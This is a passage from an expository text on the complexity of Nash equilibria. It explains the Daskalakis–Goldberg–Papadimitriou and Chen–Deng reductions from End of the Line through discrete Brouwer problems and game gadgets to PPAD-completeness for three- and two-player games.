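Fixed points can occur only near such corners, because no three of the four displacements can cancel. Daskalakis and colleagues need a quantitative version of this fact. Suppose $K$ displacements, of which $k_0, k_1, k_2, k_3$ have colours 0, 1, 2 and 3, have a sum whose coordinates are all below $\alpha K/5$ in absolute value. Then all four colours occur. If colour 1 were missing, the first coordinate of the sum would be $-\alpha k_0$, so $k_0$ would be below $K/5$. Colours 2 and 3 would then make up more than $4K/5$ of the total, so one of them would occur more than $2K/5$ times, and its coordinate would exceed $\alpha(2K/5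 - K/5) = \alpha K/5$, a contradiction. The same argument works for colours 2 and 3. If colour 0 were missing, one of the other colours would occur at least $K/3$ times, and its coordinate would be at least $\alpha K/3$, which is also a contradiction.

### Paths as tubes

To show that the discrete Brouwer problem is hard, we draw an End of the Line graph inside the cube so that all four colours meet only at its ends. We give colour 0 to almost all of the cube's interior. Each path of the graph becomes a line along the edges of cubelets, and the four cubelets around each piece of the line get the colours 1, 2, 3 and 3, forming a thin tube. A corner on the line touches colours 1, 2 and 3 but not 0. A corner on the tube's surface touches 0 and at most two of the other colours. Colour 0 reaches the middle of the tube only where the line stops, and all four colours meet there.

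The start of the given path, the node $0^n$, is an exception. Without any tubes, the face rule would make all four colours meet at one place, next to the corner of the cube where the faces with colours 1, 2 and 3 come together. The tube of $0^n$ begins at that place and covers it, so the start is not a solution. Sperner's lemma still guarantees that the four colours meet somewhere, and they now meet at the other end of the tube.

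The lines must not touch each other, although the graph's edges may join any node to any other. Let $u$ be the number that a node's string represents in binary, and let the cube have $N = 2^{n+4}$ cubelets along each side, where $n$ is the length of the strings. Measured in cubelets, the line for a node on a path or cycle runs through the points

$$(8u{+}2,\,3,\,3) \to (8u{+}6,\,3,\,3) \to (8u{+}6,\,8u{+}6,\,3) \to (8u{+}6,\,8u{+}6,\,N{-}3)$$
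$$\to (3,\,8u{+}6,\,N{-}3) \to (3,\,8u{+}10,\,N{-}3),$$

and an edge from $u$ to $v$ continues it through

$$(8v{+}2,\,8u{+}10,\,N{-}3) \to (8v{+}2,\,8u{+}10,\,3) \to (8v{+}2,\,3,\,3),$$

which is where the line for $v$ begins. (The line for $0^n$ starts slightly differently, at $(2,2,2)$.) The long stretches near the bottom of the cube all run in the second direction, and those near the top all run in the first. Stretches on the same level are therefore parallel and at least four cubelets apart, like the wires on the two sides of a circuit board. The vertical stretches that connect the levels all stand in different places.

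In two dimensions, some lines would have to cross. Goldberg describes how Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng removed each crossing by reconnecting its four arms so that the two lines turn away from each other. This changes which start is connected to which end but creates no new ends, so the two-dimensional problem is PPAD-complete too.

One complication is that the turns in the route change the order of the colours around the line. The two cubelets with colour 3 lie below the line at the start of one node and above it at the start of the next. Twisting the tube to restore the order would bring all four colours together at the twist. Daskalakis and colleagues instead let the order alternate between even-numbered and odd-numbered nodes. This requires every edge to join an even-numbered node to an odd-numbered one, which we can arrange by replacing each node $x$ with two nodes, $x0$ and $x1$, and an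 edge from the first to the second.

The three-bit graph used earlier to illustrate End of the Line had the paths 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and 010 → 111. Doubling the nodes gives four-bit strings and a cube with 256 cubelets along each side, or about 17 million cubelets. The end 110 becomes 1101, which is binary for 13, so its line stops at $(3, 114, 253)$. The other path starts at $(34, 3, 3)$ and stops at $(3, 130, 253)$. These three points are the only panchromatic corners, and we can read the solutions off their coordinates.

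A circuit $C$ can compute the colour of any cubelet without following a line, because the coordinates of most stretches identify the node they belong to. For example, the second coordinate on a top-level stretch that leaves $u$ is $8u+10$. The circuit recovers $u$, computes $v = S(u)$, checks that $P(v) = u$, and compares the first coordinate with $8v+2$ to see whether the stretch reaches the cubelet. So $C$ is only polynomially larger than $S$ and $P$, and the discrete Brouwer problem is at least as hard as End of the Line.

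### Numbers as probabilities

The remaining task is to turn $C$ into a game. A player $a$ with two strategies, 0 and 1, can represent any number between 0 and 1 as $p_a$, its probability of choosing 1. Three such players represent a point in the cube, and other players do the calculations.

The game needs very many players, so its payoffs must have a short description. Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced graphical games for this purpose in 2001. Each player is a node of a graph, and its payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. The edges can be directed, so one player can affect another's payoff without being affected in return.

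A gadget is a small graphical game that forces an output player's probability to equal some function of the input players' probabilities. The gadget for multiplying by a constant $s \ge 0$ has an input player $a$, an output player $c$ and an auxiliary player $w$. Player $c$ earns 1 for differing from $w$:

| | $w$ plays 0 | $w$ plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ plays 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $c$ plays 1 | 1 | 0 |

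Player $w$ earns $s$ if it plays 0 while $a$ plays 1, and it earns 1 if it plays 1 while $c$ plays 1:

| | $w$ plays 0 | $w$ plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ plays 0, $c$ plays 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ plays 0, $c$ plays 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ plays 1, $c$ plays 0 | $s$ | 0 |
| $a$ plays 1, $c$ plays 1 | $s$ | 1 |

So $w$ expects $s\,p_a$ from playing 0 and $p_c$ from playing 1. The claim is that in every ε-well-supported equilibrium with $\varepsilon < 1$,

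$$p_c = \min(s\,p_a,\, 1) \pm \varepsilon,$$

where $\pm\varepsilon$ means that the two sides differ by at most ε.

Suppose that $p_c$ is larger than $s\,p_a + \varepsilon$. Then $w$ earns over $\varepsilon$ more from playing 1 than from playing 0, so it plays 1 for certain. Player $c$ then earns 1 from playing 0 and nothing from playing 1, so it plays 0 for certain. This makes $p_c = 0$, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that $p_c$ is smaller than $\min(s\,p_a, 1) - \varepsilon$. Then $w$ plays 0 for certain, and $c$ responds by playing 1 for certain. This makes $p_c = 1$, which is again a contradiction.

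With $s = \tfrac12$ and $p_a = 0.6$, for example, the exact equilibrium has $p_c = 0.3$ and $p_w = \tfrac12$. Player $c$ has no reason of its own to choose 0.3, since it is indifferent as long as $w$ tosses a fair coin. But any other value would give $w$ a strict preference, and $c$ would then want to move $p_c$ to 0 or 1. The gadget relies on the property of mixed equilibria mentioned at the start, that each player's probabilities have to make another player indifferent.

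### A kit of gadgets

Changing what $w$ earns from playing 0 gives the other arithmetic gadgets. In each, $w$ still expects $p_c$ from playing 1, and $c$ still earns 1 for differing from $w$. The same proof shows that the error is at most ε.

| Gadget | What $w$ expects from playing 0 | Output $p_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant $t$ | $t$ | $t$ |
| Copy | $p_a$ | $p_a$ |
| Sum | $p_a + p_b$ | $\min(p_a + p_b,\, 1)$ |
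| Difference | $p_a - p_b$ | $\max(p_a - p_b,\, 0)$ |
| Product | $p_a p_b$ | $p_a p_b$ |

The reduction never has to multiply two players' probabilities, so it does not need the product gadget. Avoiding this gadget matters for games with only two players.

Comparisons and logic need no auxiliary player. It is enough to choose what the output player $c$ itself expects from its two strategies.

| Gadget | $c$ expects from 0 | $c$ expects from 1 | Output $p_c$ |
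|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | $p_a$ | $p_b$ | 1 if $p_a < p_b - \varepsilon$, 0 if $p_a > p_b + \varepsilon$ |
| Or | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac12 p_a + \tfrac12 p_b$ | 1 if either input is 1, otherwise 0 |
| And | $\tfrac34$ | $\tfrac12 p_a + \tfrac12 p_b$ | 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0 |
| Not | $p_a$ | $1 - p_a$ | the opposite of the input |

If ε is below ¼ and the inputs are exact bits (probabilities of exactly 0 or 1), the logic gadgets compute without error and output exact bits. A circuit of any size built from these gadgets therefore also outputs exact bits. The sum gadget could also compute "or", but each gate would then add an error of up to ε.

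If the inputs are not clean bits, the outputs may be anything. For example, the three-player game from the beginning amounts to two copy operations and a negation connected in a ring, and in its only equilibrium every probability is ½.

A gadget doesn't affect its input players' payoffs, so one gadget's output can serve as another's input. To keep the number of neighbours small, we first copy any player whose value several gadgets use. Every player in the finished game then has at most three neighbours, so its payoffs fit in a small table.

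We can also connect gadgets in a loop. If gadgets that compute $\tfrac12 p_a + \tfrac14$ have $a$ itself as their output player, every exact equilibrium must satisfy $p_a = \tfrac12 p_a + \tfrac14$, so $p_a = \tfrac12$. The equilibrium conditions impose this equation directly, so no player has to repeat a calculation until it converges. The errors of the three gadgets add up to at most $3\varepsilon$, and solving the equation doubles this, so $p_a$ is within $6\varepsilon$ of $\tfrac12$ in any ε-well-supported equilibrium.

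In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) define much the same gates without players. Each gate is a constraint on numbers between 0 and 1 that must hold to within ε. The Boolean gates also accept and produce values within ε of 0 or 1. A network of these constraints, which may contain loops, is called a generalised circuit. The paper proves that finding values that satisfy one is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6.

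### From coordinates to displacements and back

Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities of the three players that represent a point. To find out which cubelet contains it, the game extracts the first $n$ binary digits of each coordinate. Starting with $x_1 = x$, it computes for $i = 1, \dots, n$

$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i > 2^{-i} \\ 0 & \text{if } x_i < 2^{-i} \end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{i+1} = x_i - b_i\,2^{-i}.$$

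Each round uses a constant, a comparator, a multiplication by a constant and a subtraction. For $x = 0.7$ and three binary digits, the first comparison gives 1 and leaves 0.2, the second gives 0, and the third gives 1. The digits 101 represent 5, and 0.7 lies in the layer of cubelets between 5/8 and 6/8.

The errors grow by at most $3\varepsilon$ per round. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that all $n$ digits are correct and clean bits if the coordinate is more than $3n\varepsilon$ away from every multiple of $2^{-n}$. The digits then enter a network of logic gadgets with one output player for every gate of $C$. The circuit outputs the colour as six bits, which specify whether to increase each coordinate, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

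Finally, the game feeds the displacement back. For the first coordinate, a copy gadget produces $x'$ from $x$, a sum gadget adds the increase $\delta_x^+$, and a difference gadget subtracts the decrease $\delta_x^-$. The output player of the last gadget is the same player that represents $x$, so every exact equilibrium must satisfy

$$x = x + \delta_x^+ - \delta_x^- ,$$

and likewise for $y$ and $z$. Hence the displacement must be zero. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium the three gadgets can each err by ε, so each coordinate of the displacement must be within $3\varepsilon$ of zero.

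As it stands, this game doesn't work, because it can have equilibria far from any panchromatic corner. At a point well inside a cubelet, the digits are correct and the circuit outputs one of the four displacements. None of these is zero, so no such point can belong to an equilibrium. The game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, so every equilibrium must lie where the digit extraction fails, on or very close to the boundaries between cubelets. There, some of the extracted bits may be fractions, and the logic gadgets may turn them into any displacement, including zero. This can happen even on the boundary between two cubelets that both have colour 1. Daskalakis and colleagues also consider letting the circuit look for a panchromatic corner nearby and output zero if it finds one, but the false equilibria on the boundaries would remain.

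### Why no comparator can handle a tie

The trouble comes from the comparator, whose output player is indifferent when the inputs are equal and may then choose any probability. No choice of payoffs can force a definite answer in this case.

No gadget can output exactly 1 if $p_a < p_b$ and 0 if $p_a \ge p_b$. If one did, we could fix $p_b = 1$ with a constant gadget and let $a$ copy the comparator's output. If $p_a = 1$, the output would be 0, and copying it would give $p_a = 0$. If $p_a < 1$, the output would be 1, and copying it would give $p_a = 1$. Both cases are contradictory, so the game would have no equilibrium, which violates Nash's theorem. The real comparator avoids the contradiction because it may output 1 when the inputs are tied at 1.

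The more general reason is that expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so a limit of equilibria is again an equilibrium. If a comparator outputs 1 whenever $p_a$ is just below $p_b$ and 0 whenever it is just above, both outputs must still be allowed when the two are equal. Any gadget that converts a continuous quantity into bits has the same problem, because its output has to jump somewhere and can't be reliable at that point.

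### Averaging over nearby points

Since the unreliable places are unavoidable, Daskalakis and colleagues make sure that they have little influence. The game evaluates the colour at a small lattice of points around $(x, y, z)$, with 41 points in each direction, and feeds back the average displacement. The points are

$$(x + p\alpha,\; y + q\alpha,\; z + r\alpha), \qquad p, q, r \in \{-20, \dots, 20\},$$

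which makes $M = 41^3 = 68{,}921$ of them. Each point has its own players for extracting the digits and its own copy of the circuit.

The tolerance is $\varepsilon = \alpha^2 = 2^{-4n}$. The digits are unreliable in a zone about $6n\varepsilon$ wide around each boundary, which is much narrower than the spacing $\alpha$ between lattice points. The whole lattice is only $40\alpha$ wide, much less than a cubelet, so it can straddle at most one boundary in each direction. At most one of the 41 values of each coordinate is therefore unreliable. Each unreliable value affects a layer of $41^2$ points, so at most $3 \times 41^2 = 5{,}043$ points are affected, and at least 63,878 evaluations are reliable.

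As the lattice moves across a boundary, its layers cross one at a time, so the average displacement changes gradually instead of jumping as a single evaluation would. The layer on the boundary carries only 1/41 of the weight, so the average behaves like a continuous function with a small disturbance from the faulty evaluations.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so adding up tens of thousands of bits before scaling them would give 1. The game therefore multiplies each bit by $\alpha/M$ before adding, which keeps every partial sum tiny.

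We can now add up the errors. The feedback makes each coordinate of the average displacement zero up to $3\varepsilon$. Computing the average increase takes $M$ multiplications and $M - 1$ additions, each with an error of up to ε, and computing the average decrease takes as many again. Altogether, the true average of the displacements differs from zero by at most

$$3\varepsilon + 2(2M-1)\varepsilon = (4M+1)\varepsilon$$

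in each coordinate. Multiply by $M$ to get the sum over all lattice points. The unreliable points contribute at most α each, so the sum over the sound points is at most

$$5{,}043\,\alpha + M(4M+1)\,\varepsilon .$$

The second term is about $1.9 \times 10^{10}\,\alpha^2$. For $n = 11$ this is roughly $4{,}500\,\alpha$, and each further digit divides the coefficient of α by four, so the total stays below $10{,}000\,\alpha$. (If $n$ is 10 or less, there are at most about a billion cubelets, and a computer can search them directly.) The fact about cancelling displacements applies when the total is below one fifth of the number of sound points times α, which is about $12{,}775\,\alpha$. So all four colours occur among the sound evaluations.

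The lattice is smaller than a cubelet, so all the cubelets it touches share a corner, and that corner is panchromatic. Given an equilibrium, a computer reads the approximate position from $x$, $y$ and $z$, checks the few corners nearby, and converts the panchromatic one into an end of a path. The lattice has 41 points per direction, but by the same argument 19 would suffice when $n$ is large enough, since the $3 \times 19^2 = 1{,}083$ unreliable points would be less than a fifth of the remaining 5,776.

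### The faces of the cube

Near the faces, the gadgets could create false equilibria because they keep values between 0 and 1. For example, a loop that imposes $p_a = \min(p_a + \tfrac14, 1)$ has a solution at $p_a = 1$, even though the displacement there is not zero. The colour rule for the faces prevents this by making the displacements point inwards.

Suppose a point has $x$ at most $21\alpha$ and its other two coordinates are not so close to a face. Subtracting different multiples of $\alpha$ from $x$ may give 0 more than once, so some lattice points coincide. But all the values of $x$ are far below $2^{-n}$, the first boundary between cubelets, so their digits are all reliably zero. Only $y$ and $z$ can make an evaluation unreliable, so at least $39 \times 41^2 = 65{,}559$ evaluations are reliable, all in the layer of cubelets next to the face. The face rule keeps at least one of the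 four colours out of any such neighbourhood. If colour 0 is missing, for instance, one of the other three must occur at least 21,853 times among the reliable evaluations. The unreliable evaluations, at most 3,362, are too few to cancel this, so there is no equilibrium here. The same argument covers the other faces.

### Other ways to get clean bits

Goldberg notes that for a fixed number of dimensions, one can interpolate between the colours more directly instead of using the lattice. He, Papadimitriou and Savani did this in their work on path-following methods.

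*Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) reduces the repair to a single gate, called PURIFY. Each value is either a clean bit (0 or 1) or a third symbol that stands for everything in between. PURIFY has one input and two outputs. If the input is a clean bit, both outputs are copies of it. Otherwise at least one output is a clean bit, though the definition doesn't specify which output or which bit. Each output can then feed another PURIFY gate, and so on. An unclean value produces at most one unclean value at the next level, and a clean bit produces none, so ten levels give 1,024 outputs, of which at most one is unclean. As with the lattice, the clean outputs may disagree, but almost all the outputs are usable as inputs to a logic circuit.

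A gate of this kind is necessary because, without it, assigning the in-between value to every node would satisfy all the logic gates, much as the all-½ equilibrium does in the three-player game. Deligkas and colleagues show that the logic gates must also be robust. For example, an "and" gate with one input equal to 0 must output 0 even if its other input is unclean. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if either this kind of gate or the robustness requirement is dropped.

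### The size of the game

The finished game is large but not exponentially so. A circuit $C$ with 10,000 gates leads to about 700 million players for the gates alone, because each of the 68,921 lattice points needs its own copy of the circuit. This number grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit, but the number of cubelets is multiplied by eight with every extra digit. The tolerance $2^{-4n}$ takes only about $4n$ bits to write down, but it is exponentially small, so the theorem does not yet cover larger tolerances such as 0.01.

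Finding an equilibrium of a graphical game with two strategies per player and at most three neighbours each is thus at least as hard as End of the Line. The problem is also in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. The discrete Brouwer problem is in PPAD too, because the construction reduces it to finding an equilibrium. A full payoff table for so many players would be too long to write out, so to prove the theorem for games in normal form, Daskalakis and colleagues still had to represent all these players with only three.

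## How were many players reduced to three, and then to two?

The last step of the hardness proof turns the graphical game that simulates a Brouwer function into a game with few players, each of whom acts for many of the old ones. Goldberg and Papadimitriou worked out this step earlier in 2005. We call the players of the graphical game vertices and the players of the small game representatives.

### One representative per colour

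The reduction colours the vertices so that each vertex and the vertices that affect its payoff all have different colours. Each colour has one representative, whose pure strategies are pairs consisting of a vertex of that colour and an action for it. Suppose a representative picks vertex $v$ with action $a$. If the other representatives pick all the vertices that affect $v$, the representative earns what $v$ would earn in the graphical game with these actions; otherwise it earns 0.

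A representative picks only one vertex at a time. If two vertices that affect $v$ had the same colour, the representatives could never pick both at once, and nobody would ever earn $v$'s payoff.

Here is an example with four vertices, each of which plays 0 or 1.

| Vertex | Affected by | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 if both play 0, ⅓ if both play 1, otherwise 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 for differing from vertex 1, otherwise 0 |
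| 3 | 2 | ⅕ for matching vertex 2, otherwise 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 for differing from vertex 3, otherwise 0 |

Let $q_i$ be the probability that vertex $i$ plays 1. Vertex 1's expected payoff is $q_2/3$ from playing 1 and $1 - q_2$ from playing 0. If it strictly preferred either action, vertex 2 would respond with the opposite one, which would reverse vertex 1's preference. So vertex 1 must be indifferent, which gives $q_2 = \tfrac34$. Vertex 2 is therefore mixing, which requires $q_1 = \tfrac12$. Vertex 3 then plays 1 to match vertex 2 as often as possible, and vertex 4 plays 0. The only equilibrium is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac34, 1, 0)$.

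Two colours are enough, because only one other vertex affects each vertex. Let vertices 1 and 3 be red and vertices 2 and 4 blue. The small game then has two players, Red and Blue, with four strategies each.

As it stands, this game has an equilibrium in which vertices 3 and 4 are never picked. Suppose Red always picks vertex 1 and tosses a fair coin for its action, while Blue always picks vertex 2 and plays 1 with probability ¾. Red earns ¼ on average and could earn at most ¾ × ⅕ = 0.15 by switching to vertex 3. Blue earns ½ and would earn nothing by switching to vertex 4, because Red never picks vertex 3. Neither representative can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium, but it contains no information about vertices 3 and 4.

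### Matching pennies for high stakes

To prevent this, Daskalakis and colleagues make the representatives play a second game at the same time. They number the vertices of each colour from 1 to $k$, adding isolated vertices to any colour that has too few. They then divide the representatives into pairs, each with a pursuer and an evader. Whenever both pick vertices with the same number, the pursuer gains a large amount $M$ and the evader loses $M$, whatever actions they choose for those vertices. If the payoffs of the graphical game lie between 0 and 1 and $M$ is large enough, every representative must pick each of its vertices with a probability within $1/M$ of the fair share, $1/k$.

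This has a short proof for $M > k$. Let $p_i$ and $e_i$ be the probabilities with which the pursuer and the evader pick their $i$-th vertices. The graphical game changes the difference between the payoffs of two vertices by at most 1, which a difference of $1/M$ in probability is enough to offset. So the pursuer uses its $i$-th vertex only if $e_i$ is within $1/M$ of the evader's largest probability. That largest probability is at least $1/k$, so $e_i$ is positive, which means that the evader uses its $i$-th vertex too. The evader does so only if $p_i$ is within $1/M$ of the pursuer's smallest probability. So every vertex that the pursuer uses has nearly the smallest probability. If the smallest were zero, all the $p_i$ would be at most $1/M$, which is less than $1/k$, and they could not add up to 1. So the pursuer uses every vertex, and all the $p_i$ lie within $1/M$ of each other and hence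 of $1/k$. Since the pursuer uses every vertex, the same holds for all the $e_i$.

In the example, let Red be the pursuer and let $M = 10$. Vertices 1 and 2 form the first pair, and vertices 3 and 4 form the second. The equilibrium in which both players ignored vertices 3 and 4 disappears, because Blue would now lose 10 every time and would switch to vertex 4. Only the following equilibrium remains.

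| Representative | Vertex | Picks it and plays 0 | Picks it and plays 1 | Picks it at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 9/37 | 9/37 | 18/37 |
| Red | 3 | 0 | 19/37 | 19/37 |
| Blue | 2 | 25/201 | 75/201 | 100/201 |
| Blue | 4 | 101/201 | 0 | 101/201 |

Pairing works only with an even number of representatives, but three can play in a ring, like the players in the three-player game at the start. The first gains $M$ for matching the second's number, the second gains $M$ for matching the third's, and the third loses $M$ for matching the first's. The same argument, applied around the ring, shows that all three must pick their vertices almost equally often.

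### Reading the equilibrium back

We recover a vertex's mixed strategy by dividing the probability of each of its actions by the total probability of picking that vertex. For vertex 2 this gives (75/201)/(100/201) = ¾, and the other three vertices give ½, 1 and 0. These probabilities are exactly those in the equilibrium of the graphical game.

This works even though the representatives don't pick their vertices exactly equally often. When a representative compares two actions for the same vertex $v$, the matching-pennies payments are the same for both, so they cancel. The rest of the representative's payoff is $v$'s expected payoff in the graphical game, multiplied by the probability $T$ that the other representatives pick all the vertices that affect $v$. Since $T$ is positive and the same for both actions, the representative prefers the action that $v$ would prefer.

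$T$ does matter when the equilibrium is only approximate. If the small game has tolerance $\varepsilon'$, a representative may use an action that is worse by $\varepsilon'$ in the small game, which makes it worse by $\varepsilon'/T$ for the vertex. In the example $T$ is nearly ½, so the error roughly doubles. With a thousand vertices of each colour and three neighbours affecting each vertex, $T$ is about one in a billion, so $\varepsilon'$ must be a billion times smaller than the tolerance we want, which requires only about thirty more binary digits.

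The payoff table's size is also polynomial in $n$, as long as the number of colours is fixed. With $n$ vertices, $t$ actions per vertex and $r$ colours, each representative has $tn/r$ strategies, so the table has $r(tn/r)^r$ entries.

### From a payoff table to a graph

A reduction in the opposite direction turns a normal-form game with any fixed number of players into a graphical game in which each vertex has two strategies and at most three neighbours. For every player $p$ and pure strategy $j$ of the original game, one vertex represents the probability $x^p_j$ that $p$ plays $j$. Sum and product gadgets compute the expected payoff of each pure strategy from these probabilities, and other gadgets find the largest payoff among the first $j$ strategies, for each $j$.

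The graph must also ensure that each player's probabilities add up to 1 and that only best responses receive positive probability. It starts with one unit of probability and divides it between the player's last strategy and all the earlier ones. It then divides the earlier strategies' share between the second-to-last strategy and those before it, and so on. A vertex controls each division by comparing the later strategy's payoff with the best payoff among the earlier ones. The side with the higher payoff receives the whole amount, and any division is allowed in a tie.

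Suppose a player has three strategies with expected payoffs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The first step compares the third strategy with the better of the first two. They tie, so the third may get any share. The second step gives the rest to the second strategy, since 0.5 is more than 0.2. The result can be any mixture of the second and third strategies, and these mixtures are exactly the player's best responses.

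In an approximate equilibrium the gadgets make small errors, so the probabilities may not quite add up to 1 and a bad strategy may keep a tiny share. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore delete all probabilities below a threshold and rescale the rest. For $r$ players with $n$ strategies each, it is enough for the graphical game to have tolerance

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{40\,c\,r^2\,n^{r+1}},$$

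where $c$ is the largest factor by which any gadget multiplies the error. For three players with ten strategies each and $c = 4$, $\varepsilon'$ is about 14 million times smaller than ε and takes 24 more binary digits.

Together, the two reductions show that finding equilibria is equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, in graphical games with few neighbours per player and in normal-form games with a fixed number of players. The smallest number of players for which this is true was still unknown.

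### From ten players to three

If every vertex has at most three neighbours, nine colours are enough, and rounding up to an even number so that the representatives can be paired gives ten. To get down to four, one converts the ten-player game back into a graphical game. The new graph has a more regular structure, with auxiliary vertices always separating the vertices that represent numbers. All the auxiliary vertices can share one colour, and the vertices that represent numbers use three others. If two vertices of the same colour affect the same auxiliary vertex, a copy gadget replaces one of them with a copy in a different colour. Daskalakis and colleagues used this reduction to prove PPAD-completeness for four players in a report dated 26 September 2005.

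The sum gadget prevented a reduction to three players because its auxiliary vertex compares $p_a + p_b$ with $p_c$, so that vertex and the three that affect it need four different colours. In their 2009 paper, Daskalakis and colleagues replace this gadget with one of ten vertices that needs only three colours. One of its vertices has three strategies, 0, 1 and ∗, so it can represent two numbers at once. Its probability of playing 1 is an eighth of the second input, and its probability of playing ∗ is an eighth of the answer. An auxiliary vertex can then read both numbers from a single neighbour. Dividing by eight keeps the sum of the probabilities within 1, and the last stage of the gadget multiplies the answer by eight to restore it. The error grows from ε to at most 81ε, which is harmless because 81 is a constant. Placing two copy gadgets between each pair of connected gadgets allows us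 to colour every gadget separately.

Two independent proofs for three players appeared in November 2005. Chen and Deng (2005) published *3-NASH is PPAD-Complete* on 18 November. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2005) published *Three-Player Games Are Hard* on 29 November, though the manuscript is dated 17 November. V. Bubelis had proved part of the result in 1979, showing that finding equilibria is as hard with three players as with any larger number. Daskalakis and colleagues find it astonishing that nobody followed this up for three decades.

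### Why two players looked different

Researchers had good reasons to expect a fast algorithm for two players. Zero-sum games are easy to solve, two-player games with rational payoffs have rational equilibria, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm seemed to work well in practice. In early versions of their work, Daskalakis and colleagues conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

The proof technique also seemed to need at least three players. With two colours, the colouring rule lets each vertex depend on only one other, so no vertex can combine two inputs. Chen and Deng (2005), in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, mention this as one reason the two-player case might have been easier. On 4 December 2005, less than ten weeks after the four-player result, they proved that the two-player case is PPAD-complete too.

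Two players are enough because the gadgets needed to simulate a Brouwer function can handle each input separately. In the sum gadget, the auxiliary vertex $w$ gets 1 for playing 0 if $a$ plays 1, and another 1 if $b$ plays 1, so its expected payoff is the sum of two separate terms. Blue can therefore represent both $a$ and $b$, although it never picks both at once. If Red picks $w$ with action 0, it gets 1 when Blue picks either $a$ or $b$ with action 1, and averaging over Blue's choices adds the two terms. The product gadget can't work this way because $p_a p_b$ depends on what $a$ and $b$ do at the same time, but the simulation doesn't use it.

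Daskalakis and colleagues use this observation to derive the two-player theorem from their own construction with two changes. First, they use the "or" and "and" gadgets described earlier, whose payoffs are sums of separate terms. The original "or" gadget gave a payoff of 1 for playing 1 if at least one input played 1, which cannot be written as such a sum. Second, they add an extra output vertex to each comparator and logic gadget, so that every edge of the graph joins a red vertex to a blue one. The result is a polymatrix game whose graph needs only two colours, under the relaxed rule that only vertices joined by an edge must differ in colour.

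The relaxed rule makes it more important that each representative picks its vertices with equal probability. Under the original colouring rule, all of a vertex's payoffs had the same factor $T$, which cancelled out. Now each term has its own factor, the probability that the other representative picks that particular neighbour. Suppose Blue represents a hundred vertices and picks $a$ and $b$ with probability 0.011 each but $c$ with probability 0.009. Then $w$ is indifferent when $0.011\,(p_a + p_b) = 0.009\,p_c$, and the gadget's answer is 22 per cent too large. To keep such errors below the tolerance, the stakes must grow as ε shrinks, so Daskalakis and colleagues set $M = 6tn/\varepsilon$. Even an exact equilibrium of the two-player game then gives only an approximate equilibrium of the graphical game, which is enough for the hardness proof.

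Chen and Deng had avoided graphical games. In their game, the first player has $K$ nodes that represent numbers, the second has $K$ nodes that serve as intermediaries, and each node has two strategies. Every gadget, including the comparator and the logic gates, uses exactly one intermediary. A node's number is the probability that the player picks it and plays action 1, without dividing by the probability of picking the node at all. Numbers therefore range from 0 to about $1/K$, and a node stores the bit 1 if the player always plays action 1 when picking it. Because the gadgets compare these undivided probabilities, picking some nodes slightly more often than others changes only the largest number a node can hold and doesn't distort a sum. The game still needs matching pennies to give every node enough probability to be useful.

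### The theorem

The input to the problem $r$-Nash is an $r$-player game in normal form and an integer $A$, with $A$ and all payoffs in binary, and the task is to find a $1/A$-well-supported equilibrium. This problem is PPAD-complete for every fixed number of players $r \ge 2$. Finding such an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete for graphical games in which each player has two strategies and at most three neighbours.

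Hardness for more than two players follows from the two-player case, because we can add players who have only one strategy. For graphical games, we can't lower the limit of three neighbours to two unless PPAD problems have fast algorithms, because Edith Elkind, Leslie Goldberg and Paul Goldberg found a polynomial-time algorithm for games with two strategies per player and at most two neighbours.

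The theorem also holds for ε-approximate equilibria, since a computer can quickly convert them into well-supported ones. As Chen and Deng point out, it also holds for exact equilibria in two-player games, because an exact equilibrium is also an approximate one and two-player games have rational equilibria of polynomial length.

Chen and Deng's proof shows only that equilibria are hard to find to within an exponentially small error. With $K = 2^m$ nodes per player and a Brouwer function given on cubelets of side $2^{-n}$, they use a tolerance of $2^{-(m+4n)}$ and stakes of $M = 2^{4(m+n)+1}$. If the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the tolerance becomes about $2^{-(5m+8n+1)}$. Chen, Deng and Teng soon extended the result, in *Computing Nash Equilibria* (2006), to errors that shrink only polynomially with the size of the game.

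The problem is hard even without huge payoffs. Daskalakis and colleagues cite results showing that it remains PPAD-complete when every payoff is either 1 or −1. The games are still enormous, however, and two representatives for the 700 million vertices in the earlier example would need a table of about $10^{18}$ payoffs.

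## What changes if the equilibrium must be exact?

Finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players. For three or more, the PPAD-completeness result covers only approximate equilibria, because a game's exact equilibria may all involve irrational probabilities.

### Two players and linear equations

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies it uses with positive probability. Once we know the supports of a two-player equilibrium, we can find the probabilities by solving linear equations. In the game we used to illustrate the Lemke–Howson algorithm, suppose the row player uses strategies 2 and 3 and the column player uses 4 and 5. If the row player chooses 2 with probability $p$, the column player expects $2p + 3(1-p)$ from strategy 4 and $4p$ from strategy 5. These are equal when $p = 3/5$. If the column player chooses 4 with probability $q$, the row player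 expects $5 - 3q$ from strategy 2 and $6 - 6q$ from strategy 3, which are equal when $q = 1/3$. The unused strategy 1 would earn the row player 3 instead of 4, so this is an equilibrium, the same one the algorithm found.

The same method works for any pair of supports, because the conditions are always linear. If linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients have a solution, they have a rational one with polynomially many digits, and linear programming finds it quickly. The hard part is finding the supports. Two players with twenty strategies each have about $10^{12}$ pairs of supports.

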